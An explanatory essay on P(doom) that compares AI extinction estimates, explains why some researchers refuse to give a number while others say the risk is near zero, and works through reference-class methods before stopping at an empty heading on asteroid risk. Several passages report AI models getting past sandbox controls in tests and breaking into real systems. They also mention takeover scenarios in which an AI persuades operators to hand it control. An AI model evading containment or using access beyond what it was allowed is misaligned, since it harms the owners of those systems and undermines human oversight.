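# Why some machine learning experts refuse to put a number on AI extinction, and how to count them

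## What is a researcher being asked when asked for the probability of AI extinction?

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, for his P(doom). Hassabis replied that he had no such number, because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there". He did not know how other people arrived at theirs, and he found the notion a little ridiculous. He added that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible, which he thought sobering enough (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*).

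Fridman had explained P(doom), in passing, as the probability that human civilization destroys itself. He didn't mention AI or specify a date, and a civilization can collapse while most of its people survive. Hassabis talked about AI anyway, presumably because both men knew what the term usually means.

The phrase "p(doom)" comes from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in 2009. The following year he mockingly suggested that anyone curious about p(DOOM) might do better than to consult an organisation that collects donations for preventing it. The term became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. It reached the general news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (roughly, making AI systems do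 what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, posted that AI "could kill all humans" and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Harford (2026) quotes the post in *The problem with P(doom)* and asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He points out that a forecast needs a defined outcome and a deadline so that people can check it.

### What the question leaves open

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that some people use "AI extinction" literally, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. But people could lose control of their future for good and still live for millennia, and a disaster could kill a billion people and leave the rest to rebuild. The few researchers who have answered more than one version of the question show how much the wording matters. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of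 training AI from human feedback, put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given anything from 5% to 50%, depending on what counts as doom. Even "x-risk", short for existential risk, has to be defined. The mathematician Timothy Gowers specifies that he uses it for extinction by AI, not extinction in general (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

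The deadline matters about as much. Hubinger puts the risk of human extinction at more than 10%, and *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) gives Hinton's figure as 10% to 20%. These look similar, but Hubinger's covers one decade and Hinton's covers three, so comparing them requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the risk is the same every year, a 90% chance of surviving one decade becomes a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% chance of surviving three. Hubinger's 10% then becomes 27% over thirty years, which is above the top of Hinton's range. Under the same assumption, Hinton's range is equivalent to between about 3.5% and 7% per decade. But someone who thinks that nearly all the danger lies in the next ten years will give almost the same number for ten years as for thirty.

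In 2024 Hinton gave two estimates, more than 50% from his own reasoning alone and 10% to 20% after taking other people's views into account, so the lower range partly reflects their judgment.

Deadlines can also change when forecasts are retold. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, which criticises these figures, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030". At a constant yearly risk, 10% over a decade is about 4% by 2030, so the error more than doubles the risk Hubinger described. Harford mentions a set of forecasts, made by AI systems, that depend heavily on the deadline. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. This outcome is again different from extinction, so a low number for it does not straightforwardly contradict Hubinger.

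Then there is the matter of what the speaker takes for granted. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts about 50% on everyone dying because of the development of AI systems smarter than humans. A reader can take this as a forecast of what will happen, or as a forecast of what will happen if someone builds such systems. The two are related by a short formula:

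P(extinction) = P(superhuman AI) × P(extinction | superhuman AI)

The upright bar means "given that", and the formula ignores the chance that a weaker AI causes extinction. If Irving's 50% is the last term, and a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI this century, the overall figure for the century is 30%. The two figures are nearly the same for a reader who thinks superhuman AI is almost certain this century, but someone who thinks it is centuries away can accept Irving's 50% and still not worry much.

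A researcher's answer also depends on what countermeasures they assume. Scribner reproduces a chart of expert estimates, from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 is 21.5%, assuming the AI business continues on its current path. Other people give very low figures because they expect humanity to step in before things go that far. Two researchers could agree on every technical question and still answer 20% and 1%, because one assumed that nobody would intervene and the other expected governments and laboratories to act.

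Defenders of the question fairly reply that "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer than "my P(doom) is 50%", and that anyone who gives a number can say what it refers to. Organisers of large surveys and forecasting tournaments specify this in advance. In an expert survey, many specialists answer a fixed set of questions, usually once, and the organisers report a summary such as the median, or middle answer. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities over weeks or months and often debate one another. The organisers reward good forecasts using a scoring rule, a formula that grades each probability once the outcome is known, or some substitute if the outcome is too far off. However, a question with fixed wording can still cover more than one outcome. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey answered a question about human extinction "or" similarly severe and permanent disempowerment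 within a hundred years.

### Two meanings of probability

Even if everyone agrees on the outcome, the date and the assumptions, a researcher may be unwilling to give a number, because "probability" has two ordinary meanings and only one of them clearly applies to AI extinction.

In the first meaning, a probability is a frequency. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a car insurer who estimates how likely a new customer is to have an accident by looking at past accidents among similar drivers. If 400 out of 10,000 drivers in the customer's city had an accident last year, the insurer can start from 4%. Those 10,000 drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases thought similar enough to the new one to estimate how often the event happens. The insurer can narrow the class by age or type of car, and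 will get a somewhat different number each time. Choosing the class therefore takes some judgement, but anyone who doubts the 4% can check it by counting the accidents.

In the second meaning, a probability is a degree of belief, also called a subjective probability. A woman on a train says she is 90% sure that she locked her front door. The door is either locked or it isn't, and she has no record of similar mornings. Her number should still guide her choices. She might be offered a choice between winning a prize if the door is locked and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. If she really is 90% sure, she should be indifferent when 90 of the balls are red and prefer the bag when 95 are. People who use probability in this way also expect a person's numbers to be consistent, so she cannot be 90% sure that the door is locked and 30% sure that it is unlocked.

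There are no past cases of AI extinction to count, so the figures known as P(doom) are subjective probabilities. Researchers who give a number and those who refuse mainly disagree about whether such a number can be justified without comparable cases. But some of the disagreement comes from misunderstanding the question. A researcher may think he is being asked for a frequency and correctly answer that there isn't one, when the interviewer only wanted to know how worried he is.

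### Five kinds of answer

The simplest answer is a single number, such as Irving's 50%.

Others give a range. Scribner lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike once gave 10% to 90%. Readers cannot tell from the figures alone why a speaker gives a range. The speaker may hold an imprecise probability, meaning that no single number inside the range represents the belief better than the others. Or the speaker may have a favourite number and prefer not to defend it, or may, like Aaronson, be using a different definition of doom for each end of the range.

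A near-zero estimate is a probability far below 1%, or a comparison that implies one. The software engineer Grady Booch has compared the risk to the chance that all the oxygen in a room spontaneously moves into one corner, which a physicist could calculate to be extremely small. Comparisons vary in precision. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, and scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. More recently, in Scribner's account, he called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which gives an upper limit that depends on how likely one thinks nuclear war is. He answered the question both times, so it would be a mistake to count him among the people who decline to.

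Some speakers will say only that the risk is above zero. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle, "It's not zero", and said that anything beyond that would be guessing. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, since one in a billion and 99% are both above zero. In practice, people say it to convey that the subject deserves attention. Hassabis only partly fits this group, because he rejected the question before half answering it and because "probably non-negligible" goes further than Ibrahim's answer. He gave a similar answer on *Hard Fork*, another podcast, in early 2024. According to the paraphrase in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he called it nonsense to attach a probability and said in the same answer that the risk was non-zero.

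The remaining type of answer is a refusal, in which the researcher declines to give any probability, whatever the reason. A researcher who criticizes such estimates but still gives one has not refused. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", but Scribner rightly still lists him at 10% to 20%, because he gives that figure despite thinking poorly of it.

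### Reasons for refusing

People object to the number for quite different reasons, and what we can infer about their beliefs depends on the reason. Several of the clearest statements of these objections come from writers and engineers outside machine learning research.

One complaint is that the question is ill-defined. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a title taken from a phrase of the AI researcher Samuel Marks, asks what could be similarly bad to extinction. He would like to treat risk as the product of the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. But the hazard here is "AI", a word he considers far too loose for the purpose. An interviewer can address such an objection by naming an outcome, a date and a type of system. If the researcher still declines to give a number, there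 must be another reason.

Better wording does not help when a researcher thinks the number has no basis. Hassabis gave this reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue it most fully. They say that people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it includes a number, because numbers usually come from a grounded method, and that no such method exists for AI extinction. They object to governments acting on these forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic activity. Someone who refuses for this reason may think the risk is small or large, or may have no settled view.

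A third group worries about how the audience will interpret a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people hear "10%" from a senior Anthropic researcher and assume that an expert has measured something. Gold builds infrastructure for AI systems and is not a machine learning researcher. He grants that technical people can usefully put probabilities on uncertain beliefs to compare them, but he calls it irresponsible to announce the number in public with no evidence behind it. He wants worried researchers to explain, without a number, how things could go wrong. He recommends *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026), an essay in which another engineer recalls a student prank. Cantrill and some friends told a room full of humanities students that a virus was spreading through their computers, and could not stop the panic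 that followed. Somebody who keeps quiet for this reason could still have a private P(doom), even a high one.

The last objection is that the topic distracts from harms AI is doing now or will do soon. The columnist Natasha Lennard gives data centres and AI weapons as examples (Lennard, 2026, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). Some veterans of the field make similar objections. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, said in an interview that he wants the debate to address near-term, obvious risks (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, harmless as a side topic but "very, very harmful" once it dominates public discussion (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

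This objection often implies a low estimate. Kaplan also calls the idea of AI rising up to wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense", which is hard to read as agnosticism, and few people who put the probability of extinction at 30% would call discussion of it a distraction. But someone could think the danger is real and still call discussion of it a distraction, because they believe public attention will do little about extinction and could do a good deal about weapons and data centres.

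## Which researchers decline to give a number, and which say it is close to zero?

Many people made their latest public statements about P(doom) in response to one resignation. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The post had 156 million views within about a week, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026).

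Hubinger replied within an hour and a half. He agreed with Coxon and gave his figure of more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, then posted that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) quotes both replies.

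Of the three, only Hubinger gave a percentage in these posts. Coxon and Marks wrote "could", which fits any probability above zero. People soon got this wrong. Cantrill, for instance, attributes the "more than 10%" to Coxon and describes Hubinger as agreeing with it.

Hubinger's number was not unusually high for the industry. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that in 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a broader outcome than extinction. But Hubinger's number reached a much larger audience. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this partly to the events of the preceding months. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the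 systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Lambert, himself a machine learning researcher, counts "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of AI risk. That shows where he thinks Hubinger stands relative to other people, but not what his own number would be.

### Who attacked the number, and who attacked the idea

Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon also rejected the warning, while a number of AI researchers backed it. Some of the critics who wrote at any length over the next week objected to putting a probability on extinction, and others thought extinction itself far-fetched.

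Cantrill, who builds computers for a living and is not a machine learning researcher, questioned the evidence for the number and also gave a reason to think the danger is small. He said the figure would mean, for the parents of a newborn, a greater than one in ten chance that AI kills their child before middle school, and he demanded evidence to match so extraordinary a claim. He also argued that engineering takes physical work as well as intelligence, and that AI can act in the physical world only through machines that people have built and allowed it to use. If that argument is right, the probability is low, so anyone who accepts it has started to estimate the risk.

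Gold, the infrastructure engineer who asked AI researchers to stop publishing such figures, criticized both the lack of data and the credentials of the people behind the number. He pointed out that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. The argument about credentials seems weaker, since Hinton has worked on neural networks for about half a century and gives a similar range. And if the problem is that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, as Gold also says, more experience would not solve it.

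The journalist Josh Marshall was blunter, writing in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that the people exchanging probabilities had no "ability or framework" for assigning them. He compared the exchange to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory. Still, he warned readers on the left against dismissing the affair as an industry scare story. He relied on a remark by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of today's AI, which he took to mean that Coxon's fears were plausible but too alarmist about timing. But Marcus made the narrower claim that Coxon's first-hand account of how people at the two companies think was plausible.

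Other critics addressed the predicted extinction itself without giving a number. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the security researcher Nathan Hamiel called the claim that humanity is heading for extinction soon "absolutely preposterous" and discussed why people believe it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist whose academic work is on distributed algorithms rather than machine learning, tried to identify exactly which technology the Anthropic researchers feared. He takes it to be a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, running in a loop. An ordinary computer program gives the model the goal and the current situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without alarming results. The worrying kind has hacking tools and few restrictions, and runs unsupervised for days.

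Newport doubts that agents like these could become superintelligent by themselves. In a follow-up the next day, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. In both posts he asserts this more than he argues for it. His doubt is about whether anyone will build superhuman AI, not about what would happen if someone did. He could agree with Irving that superhuman AI would be about 50% likely to kill everyone and still not expect that outcome from the present companies. He gives no probability for either question, so he hasn't made a near-zero estimate or, strictly, refused to make one. He is still concerned about reckless experiments, which he expects to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he wants somebody to intervene.

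The people who attacked the number itself that September were mostly engineers and journalists. Their objection could still be right, because whether a probability needs data behind it is at least as much a question about statistics and philosophy as about neural networks. But Cantrill, Gold and Marshall don't belong in a count of machine learning experts who reject the number.

### Refusing because the number has no basis

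Hassabis is the most prominent machine learning researcher to have rejected outright the idea of putting a number on AI extinction. He did so in his July 2025 interview with Fridman, but did not argue the point at length. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued it in detail in 2024. They are Princeton computer scientists who study how well AI systems work in practice, and they are best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

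In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take the number seriously without evidence, and they think participants in the debate about AI have forgotten that a probability carries no authority by itself. One of their headings describes estimates of AI extinction risk as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or his own judgement, perhaps backed by a good record, but that none of these works for AI extinction.

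Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that participants in a large forecasting tournament gave for their estimates, and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligence. One forecaster imagined AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Another imagined it accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet so that computers would run faster. They see nothing wrong with speculating like this, but they think the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than other people's.

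The essay doesn't claim that the risk is tiny. It opens by mentioning alien invasions as something governments don't worry much about, but this isn't a comparison like LeCun's with asteroids. The 80% example is about whether a bare number deserves trust, and would work just as well for an event that really was likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that existential risks are bound to be somewhat speculative, because by the time anybody has concrete evidence it may be too late to act. They don't offer a figure of their own.

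They do say they think the published figures are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe that AI can change the world, and then they work among colleagues who believe the same. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally see a serious chance of it going badly. In the smaller community of AI safety researchers, they write, a high P(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment. Many professional forecasters have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI.

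If no method can produce a justified probability, the guesses could be too high or too low, so Narayanan and Kapoor need separate evidence that they are too high. They offer a plausible story about who joins these communities, but the opposite story is also possible. The people most frightened of AI may refuse to work on it, while those who stay have salaries and shares that make it comfortable to think the danger is small. I doubt the two effects cancel out exactly, but the essay gives no way of measuring either.

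### Close to zero

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the dangers of AI. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *Fortune* in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on 1 October. LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article, though, "zero concerns" refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems.

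Neither phrase is a probability, since a person can be unworried because he thinks the event is nearly impossible, because he trusts other people to prevent it, or because worrying would do no good. LeCun belongs among the near-zero estimates because he said earlier that doom is less likely than a deadly asteroid, which list-makers have since recorded as "below 0.01%". In the October interview he expressed the same attitude but gave no number.

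He does give some of his reasons. He said the agents in the July incident were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI was supposed to keep them in sandboxes, sealed-off environments for testing software, but the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He therefore considers such incidents "totally preventable" and thinks many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

Anthropic's experience with its own models fits this explanation only partly. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. At first Anthropic mainly blamed its operations, much as LeCun would. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more weight on the models' behaviour. The faulty test set-ups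 had given the models access to real systems, but biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to break in. These were different models from the ones that broke into Hugging Face, so LeCun may be right about OpenAI, but better sandboxes would not have corrected the reasoning of Anthropic's models.

Even if every incident so far was preventable, that isn't enough to show that extinction is hardly worth worrying about, because people would also have to keep preventing such incidents as AI systems become more capable. Marcus made a similar complaint in 2023 about an earlier piece in which LeCun argued that AI need not dominate people. In *p(doom)*, Marcus agreed that the smartest party doesn't always win, but he thought LeCun had assumed his conclusion that humans will always set the agenda. Everybody would like an AI that behaves like a brilliant, unambitious employee, but we don't know whether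 anyone can build one.

LeCun spent much of the October interview talking about the people who issue the warnings. He called effective altruism "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded", and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push. (Amodei has denied being an effective altruist.) None of this is evidence about how likely extinction is, because people with an agenda can be right. LeCun also has his own AI company, AMI Labs, which gives him some stake in how the public feels about the technology. He told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Other critics disagree and see the warnings as advertising. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer, because investors who hear that AI is dangerous conclude that it is powerful.

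A few others come close to LeCun's position. Booch's comparison with the oxygen in a room implies a far smaller probability than the asteroid comparison does. Kaplan's "complete and absolute nonsense" is as dismissive but implies no particular figure. Michael I. Jordan's complaint about superintelligence suggests that he thinks the risk is low, but he was talking about what the public should discuss, so recording his estimate as 0.01% would be a stretch.

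### Marcus gives a number after all

Marcus is harder to place, and his position has moved. In September 2026, after Coxon gave an interview to the television presenter Anderson Cooper, Marcus told readers that Cooper could stop worrying about extinction by 2030. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that machines are not trying to take over and won't be soon, and that they are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they will be eventually. He has also never seen a sophisticated explanation of how even a superintelligent machine that wanted to kill everybody would do it. He defended Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee. He thought Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies believe, but much less able to know whether they are right.

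Just over a year before he wrote this, Marcus put the risk at "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, from July 2025. The later piece reads as if he puts it at practically nothing. Two months before giving the 3% figure, he had argued in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira that extinction was vanishingly unlikely. Shapira's episode notes for *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* present the debate as a choice between about 50% and less than 1%.

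Musk prompted the change. On 9 July 2025 his company xAI unveiled a new version of its chatbot Grok, and at the launch he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Around the same time Grok was producing praise of Hitler, and xAI seemed unable to stop it. Marcus had always been more afraid of bad or reckless people using AI than of malicious machines. He thought that Musk, who had enormous wealth, political influence and plans for billions of robots, could not control his own AI and did not seem very troubled by that.

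Marcus's 3% estimate from July 2025 can be consistent with telling Anderson Cooper not to worry. The September article is about the next few years, and the 3% has no deadline, although he put the chance of Musk getting his billion robots within the decade near zero. It is less clear which outcome he considered 3% likely, because he opens the 2025 essay with humans literally going extinct and closes it with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which is a much weaker condition.

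Marcus's number more than tripled within about two months because of one company's behaviour. Someone who distrusts P(doom) could object that a calmer month might have brought it down again. A defender would reply that people are supposed to revise their probabilities when they learn something new. I think both points are right but incomplete. Marcus could explain clearly why his number had gone up, but much less clearly why it had gone up to 3% rather than 1% or 10%.

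In a 2023 essay, Marcus described a workshop near San Francisco where participants introduced themselves by giving their name and their P(doom). He did not give his own figure in the essay, except to say that it was neither 0% nor 100%, and he could not construct a realistic scenario in which literally everyone dies. He was more worried about a catastrophe that kills 1% or more of the population, which he considered much more likely. He also criticized people who dismissed the subject because nobody can estimate the risk, arguing that "just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us."

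### Worried without a firm number

Hinton's case shows that a researcher can doubt estimates of the risk without thinking the risk is negligible. In a BBC interview in September 2026, he said that a P(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford, who agrees with the second point.

These two remarks can be reconciled. A doctor faced with an unfamiliar disease might think that a 10% chance of death is not unreasonable, and also that no colleague could defend 10% against 5% or 20%. Similarly, Hinton seems to rule out figures near zero, and probably figures near 100%, without claiming to know where in between the truth lies. That would be an imprecise probability in the sense used in the previous section.

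Hinton also told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it's like not to be the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. Benthall noticed that this remark is about domination. There are billions of chickens alive today. So Hinton may fear an outcome in which people survive under the control of machines, and his 10% may not refer to the death of everyone.

In a talk that Marcus quotes in his 2023 essay, Katja Grace, who is known for running large surveys of AI researchers, worked through a long calculation and arrived at 19%. She then told the audience that they shouldn't listen to that very much, because she might change it tomorrow. Like Hinton, she gave a number despite her doubts about it, so she doesn't count as someone who refused.

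Paul Christiano gave figures in 2023 but has since switched to words. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, he wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, counts him among those who backed the warning. "Meaningful" could be 2% or 40%, and his 2023 figures don't settle which, because they were for a different outcome over a different period.

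But I would not call this a refusal either. Christiano, Coxon and Marks were making statements, and nothing suggests that any of them turned down a request for a number. A researcher who says "could" or "meaningful risk" may have a precise figure in mind and have left it out to keep the message simple, or because colleagues had just seen what happened to Hubinger. I would count a researcher as declining only if they don't give a number when someone asks for one, as Fridman asked Hassabis, or if they raise the question themselves in order to reject it.

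Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, does decline to give a number, at least in Hall's account. He "won't predict the future". He regards the incidents so far as mainly security failures, much as LeCun does, and thinks better security practice is the more attainable place to start. Unlike LeCun, he draws no conclusion about extinction, and he acknowledges that aligning AI systems looks much harder than his own work.

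Some people are still making up their minds. Gowers wrote in October 2026 that he didn't really know how worried he ought to be. Until recently climate change had been his "anxiety of choice", but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about extinction by AI. He had nevertheless agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman founded the institute after winning a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and announcing that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety.

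Gowers defends the project with a calculation. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, or 0.1% of the world's population of just over eight billion. He doesn't need to know the total risk to calculate this, but it must be at least 0.1% for a reduction of that size to be possible. So a person can find the argument convincing while leaving P(doom) open over a very wide range, but somebody who accepts "below 0.01%" has to reject it.

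### Two different claims

LeCun and Hubinger hold nearly opposite views, but each thinks he knows enough to say roughly how likely extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anybody knows enough, and if they are right, this counts against LeCun as well as Hubinger. For example, LeCun says that AI is less dangerous than asteroids, which requires some idea of how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asteroid impacts an exception among existential risks because scientists can estimate them properly, having observed thousands of small impacts and understood the physics. LeCun is therefore comparing a sound estimate of the danger from asteroids with his personal judgement of the danger from AI.

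Some people make both claims. Cantrill says that the evidence for 10% is missing and also that physical reality makes the scenario far-fetched. Marcus, in 2023, thought that P(doom) was "fiendishly hard" to calculate and that extinction was probably very unlikely. These views are consistent as long as the low estimate is a rough one. A person may be unable to choose between 0.01% and 1% and still be confident that 10% is too high. But that is an upper limit, and it needs the same sort of justification as Hubinger's lower limit.

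Among the better-known researchers, those who decline to give a number are mostly not the ones who say the risk is close to zero. LeCun and Booch readily judge the risk, and have made comparisons that put it near zero. Hassabis declines to give a number but calls the risk probably non-negligible. Hinton doubts that anybody can estimate it sensibly, yet he is one of the most prominent people warning about it. These are only a few people who spoke in public, many of them in the same few weeks, so their statements don't show how common each view is among AI researchers generally. But they do show that counting "I can't give you a number" as "about zero" will sometimes record the opposite of what the speaker believes.

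## Does the lack of comparable past events make such a number meaningless?

Someone who says that a probability of AI extinction has no basis may mean that a figure such as "10%" is meaningless. A more moderate critic thinks the number means something but is too unreliable to use. Others would accept a wide range, such as 0.1% to 30%, but no single figure inside it. People often fail to distinguish these claims. Hassabis, for example, complained that a number implies too much precision, which suggests he might accept a range, but he also found the notion a little ridiculous.

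In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to putting probabilities on unique events. But they argue that estimates for AI extinction are "extremely unreliable and lack justification", because nobody can count past cases or calculate from a theory, so the estimates rest only on personal judgement.

### Counting past cases

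No event has a single correct reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction differs from other events only in how little it resembles its closest comparisons. A coin toss closely resembles earlier ones. Two insurers who use different accident records might get risk estimates that differ by 20%, which they can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate because analysts disagree about which past events they resemble.

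The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for studying superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), thinks events that seem unique are less unusual than they look. As of 2015 no country had left the euro, so a Greek exit seemed unique. But in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, Tetlock notes that it could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. A forecaster can look up how often each of those happens, use the rates (say, 10% for one class and 25% for another) as a starting point, and then adjust for what is peculiar to Greece. Tetlock would treat even the collapse of the Soviet Union this way.

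Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even these events are far less unusual than AI extinction. They dismiss three classes of events that people have tried, namely animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They say none of these tells us anything about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is a bit hasty, because Freitas-Groff (2023) had already tried to turn such comparisons into numbers. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* gives reasons for and against using each of several classes.

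Animal extinctions are relevant because humans were once the newly arrived, more capable species, and many large animals died out soon after people reached their part of the world. Freitas-Groff combines these losses with others, including island birds killed off by invasive mammals. The share of species that disappear ranges from 0 to 67%, depending on which species he counts and how far he adjusts for humans being exceptional. An ordinary weighted average of his figures is 6.7%, but a geometric average, which gives less influence to the few very large values, is 0.5%, so the choice of average alone changes the answer about thirteenfold. The cases also differ because people design AI, whereas the extinct animals had no part in designing humans. And the comparison starts after the more capable species has arrived, so at best it helps estimate what superhuman AI would do, not whether anyone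 will build it.

The industrial revolution is weaker evidence about extinction. It shows that technology can transform a society within a few generations, but people survived it, and the steam engines had no aims of their own. One can put it in a larger class, of inventions that might have seemed threatening when they were new. None of them has wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. A run of zeros doesn't prove that the risk is zero, though, any more than three tosses without a head prove that a coin has no heads side. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard statistical starting assumption, which works as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival before he began counting. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

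0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Seven inventions that did not cause extinction give an estimate of about 6%, and 81 give about 0.6%. These are close to the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range for this class, which he gets by counting both individual inventions and broad categories of them. So the estimate can differ tenfold depending only on whether one counts, for example, each type of nuclear weapon separately. The count also cannot include an extinction, because nobody would have survived to make it.

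The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, killed thousands of people. An accident that killed everyone would be about a million times larger, and every attempt to contain it, in every country, would have to fail. Freitas-Groff tries a similar extrapolation from serious incidents involving present AI systems to one that kills eight billion people. He gets a probability of at most about 0.1% over fifty years and calls the method a "tenuous and poor fit".

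Freitas-Groff's reference classes give anything from a 1 in 10,000 to a 1 in 6 chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070, a roughly 1,700-fold range. Hinton's 10% to 20% overlaps the upper end, and LeCun's "below 0.01%" falls just outside the lower one, so each man can find a class that roughly supports his estimate. Critics of the method call this "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff accepts that it happens, but thinks it is still useful to see which comparison a person has to rely on to get a high or a low number. Comparisons with the fate of other species give the highest estimates, while comparisons with asteroids, supernovas and other proposed causes of human extinction give the lowest, at most 0.056% over fifty years.

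Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they say we can learn nothing from comparisons with past events. But they are right that getting a probability from these comparisons requires a series of choices that another sensible person would make differently.

### How scientists calculate the risk from asteroids

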